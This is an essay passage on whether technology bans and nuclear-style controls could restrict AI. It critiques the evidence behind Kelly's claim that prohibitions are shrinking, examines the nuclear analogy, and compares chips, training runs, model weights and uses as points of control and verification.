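In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that preventing an invention is easier than stopping its spread. Most cutting-edge work in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and if regulation ends it there, it often does not move elsewhere. Once the invention exists, other countries can see that it is useful and copy a working design. Heninger cites pauses of about 50 years, including the halt to most nuclear plant construction in the United States, and thinks a similar pause is plausible for AI without a global police state.

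A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replied that AI's benefits are much easier to realise than those of nuclear power. A company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later. The objection is serious because officials would have to restrict a product that was already earning money.

### Kelly's chart of shrinking prohibitions

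The American technology writer Kevin Kelly is more pessimistic. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, published on The Technium, he looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past 1,000 years and found about 40. He plotted how long each ban lasted against the year it began and found that more recent bans were shorter. Kelly concludes that prohibitions only postpone a technology, and that the delays get shorter as technology changes faster.

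But the chart includes only bans that had ended by 2026, so a ban that began in 2000 appears only if it lasted 26 years or less.

Suppose governments adopted three bans in each of 1900, 1950 and 2000. Each time, one was going to last 10 years, one 40 years and one 90 years. Bans are therefore not getting any shorter, but a chart drawn in 2026 would suggest that they are:

| Year the bans began | Bans that have ended by 2026 | Average length on the chart |
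|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10, 40 and 90 years | 47 years |
| 1950 | 10 and 40 years | 25 years |
| 2000 | 10 years | 10 years |

Statisticians avoid this mistake by counting each unfinished ban for the years it has lasted so far. In the example, six of the nine bans lasted more than 10 years. Four of those six had reached their 40th year by 2026, and two of the four continued beyond it. The estimated share of bans that last more than 40 years is therefore 6/9 × 2/4, or one-third, which is correct.

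Kelly's method would leave out two bans that are still in force, one on blinding lasers (since 1998) and one on CFCs. Recent bans may still be shorter than old ones, but his chart cannot show it. The historical dates are also uncertain. Kelly says Japan's shoguns outlawed guns for a century, while Maas describes a 250-year ban.

Kelly also argues that a technology banned in one place can thrive in another, and this argument does not depend on the chart. The argument fits encryption well but CFCs badly, because every country in the United Nations joined the treaty restricting them. A ban's length is also a poor measure of its success. For example, biologists ended their strict halt on gene splicing after about seven months because they had agreed on safety rules.

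### Which cases researchers count

Governments find it easiest to ban things they do not want, which makes bans look more effective than they are. Suppose armies want ten new weapons and have little use for another ten, and governments ban two of the wanted weapons and eight of the unwanted ones. All eight bans on unwanted weapons hold, but only one of the two bans on wanted weapons does. The overall success rate is 90 percent, even though bans on weapons that armies want succeed only half the time.

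Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint has worked, because failed treaties and frightening weapons are easy to remember, while an idea that officials rejected in a meeting may leave no record. People may also assume that an abandoned technology was never practical, even if its developers gave it up because of the danger.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* searched for possible examples of restraint by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint happens, but it cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it looks for cases where restraint occurred. Vaynman and Volpe's study is stronger in this respect because they tried to include every weapon technology, whether or not anyone had agreed to limit it.

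### The dispute over comparing AI with nuclear weapons

People who want to restrict AI often compare it to nuclear technology. Vermeer also compares it to the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that none is a perfect match. He considers whether each technology was dangerous, dual-use and difficult to develop, and whether it involved physical things that governments could control. Nuclear technology meets all four conditions. Encryption was dangerous and dual-use, but it was easy to develop and hard to control physically.

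Vermeer thinks the right way to govern AI depends on how it develops. If dangerous AI needs expensive equipment that inspectors can monitor, an international agency like the IAEA might help. If AI poses little danger, governments could leave most decisions to developers, as they did with the early internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, strict controls might fail, as they did for encryption, and shared professional rules like those for gene splicing might work better.

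Those rules depend on agreement, however. Scientists largely observed the 1974 pause on gene splicing because they agreed on a narrow set of safety problems. They have found it harder to agree on the ethics of altering human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos. The work was against the rules, but researchers who knew about it had not stopped him. Vermeer notes that many people who signed a 2023 call to pause AI development ignored it.

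In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has far more ordinary uses than nuclear technology, which matters politically mainly because it can make bombs. They add that AI has no input as easy to control as enriched uranium or plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. AI's usefulness also generally grows gradually, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position.

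The argument about inputs is persuasive over the long term but too strong for the next few years. Enriched uranium is scarce mainly because the plants are hard to build, and the same is true of the most advanced chips. The larger difference is that developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of AI capability, while the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay the spread of AI. They also acknowledge that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI's value more like a bomb's.

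They would prefer to adapt existing institutions, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the UN's civil aviation agency. American companies generally need the FDA's approval before they can sell a new medicine, so this approach does not mean waiting for harm.

NIPP (2026), a publication from an American defence policy institute, similarly argues that it is a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons to count and cap, because countries are really competing for computing power, chip factories and talent. But the main proposals for limiting AI training would count chips, not finished AI systems, so the criticism applies better to limits on military AI than to limits on computing.

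The nuclear comparison is weakest as an argument for restricting knowledge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft by Scher and colleagues, cites the American nuclear secrecy law of 1946 as a precedent for restricting AI research. But secrecy worked less well than controls on nuclear materials, and AI research often needs little equipment.

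### Chips, training runs, weights and uses

Much of this dispute treats AI as one technology. Its parts have different features:

| | Advanced chips | Large training runs | Model weights | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers or holders | A few chipmakers, many buyers | A few companies | A developer at first, anyone after publication | Over a billion people |
| Chokepoint | Chip factories and their machines | Large clusters of chips | The developer's computers until release | Partial: platforms and service providers |
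| Visibility of violations | High at factories, low for smuggled chips | High for large clusters, low for their purpose | High at publication, low for private copies | High in public, low in private |
| Substitutes | Older or less advanced chips | Existing models, more efficient training | Other open models | Depends on the use |
| Benefit given up | Large, because chips have many ordinary uses | Possibly very large | Large for users without their own models | Small for a narrow ban |
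| Reversibility | Partial, because governments can seize chips | Low once somebody copies the model | None after wide release | Depends on the harm |
| Closest earlier case | Enrichment plants | Nuclear fuel production | Encryption software | Sexual deepfakes |

Chips have the most in common with technologies that were successfully contained. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that only dozens of highly advanced factories make them. But the same chips run shopping sites, scientific models and AI assistants, so a broad restriction would disrupt many more civilian uses than restricting machines that enrich uranium.

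Training runs are harder to classify. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to fail because military and civilian uses of AI look alike and the technology will be deeply integrated into both armies and economies. This prediction goes beyond their data, which leave out technologies that only enable or improve other weapons. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that large training clusters lie between Vaynman and Volpe's easy and hard cases. Outsiders can see the buildings and power supplies, but the same cluster may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and a military research programme.

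Checking one training run could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power or how a company organises its research. Daley warns that better monitoring can increase the risk of exposing secrets, because AI that can find violations in a small amount of data can also infer secrets from it. The inspected country may then share less, which makes the other side more suspicious and leads it to demand more access. He recommends equipment that confirms only whether a run complies, but says nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

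Political leaders would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Restricting AI as successfully as nuclear technology might not be enough. AI Impacts points out that the danger from most past technologies grew with the amount people built. Two nuclear power stations, for example, produce roughly twice as much waste as one. But if one powerful AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a restriction that stopped nine out of ten developers could still fail.

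An AI model's weights can be guarded like a stock of nuclear material until they are published, but publication removes that chokepoint because people can then copy them as they copy encryption software.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate what people do with AI instead of trying to limit who has it. Inspectors could look for the effects of a prohibited act, so they would not need to examine secret models. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that governments could respond only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for a fraudulent advertisement that a platform can remove, but not for an attack that kills thousands of people.
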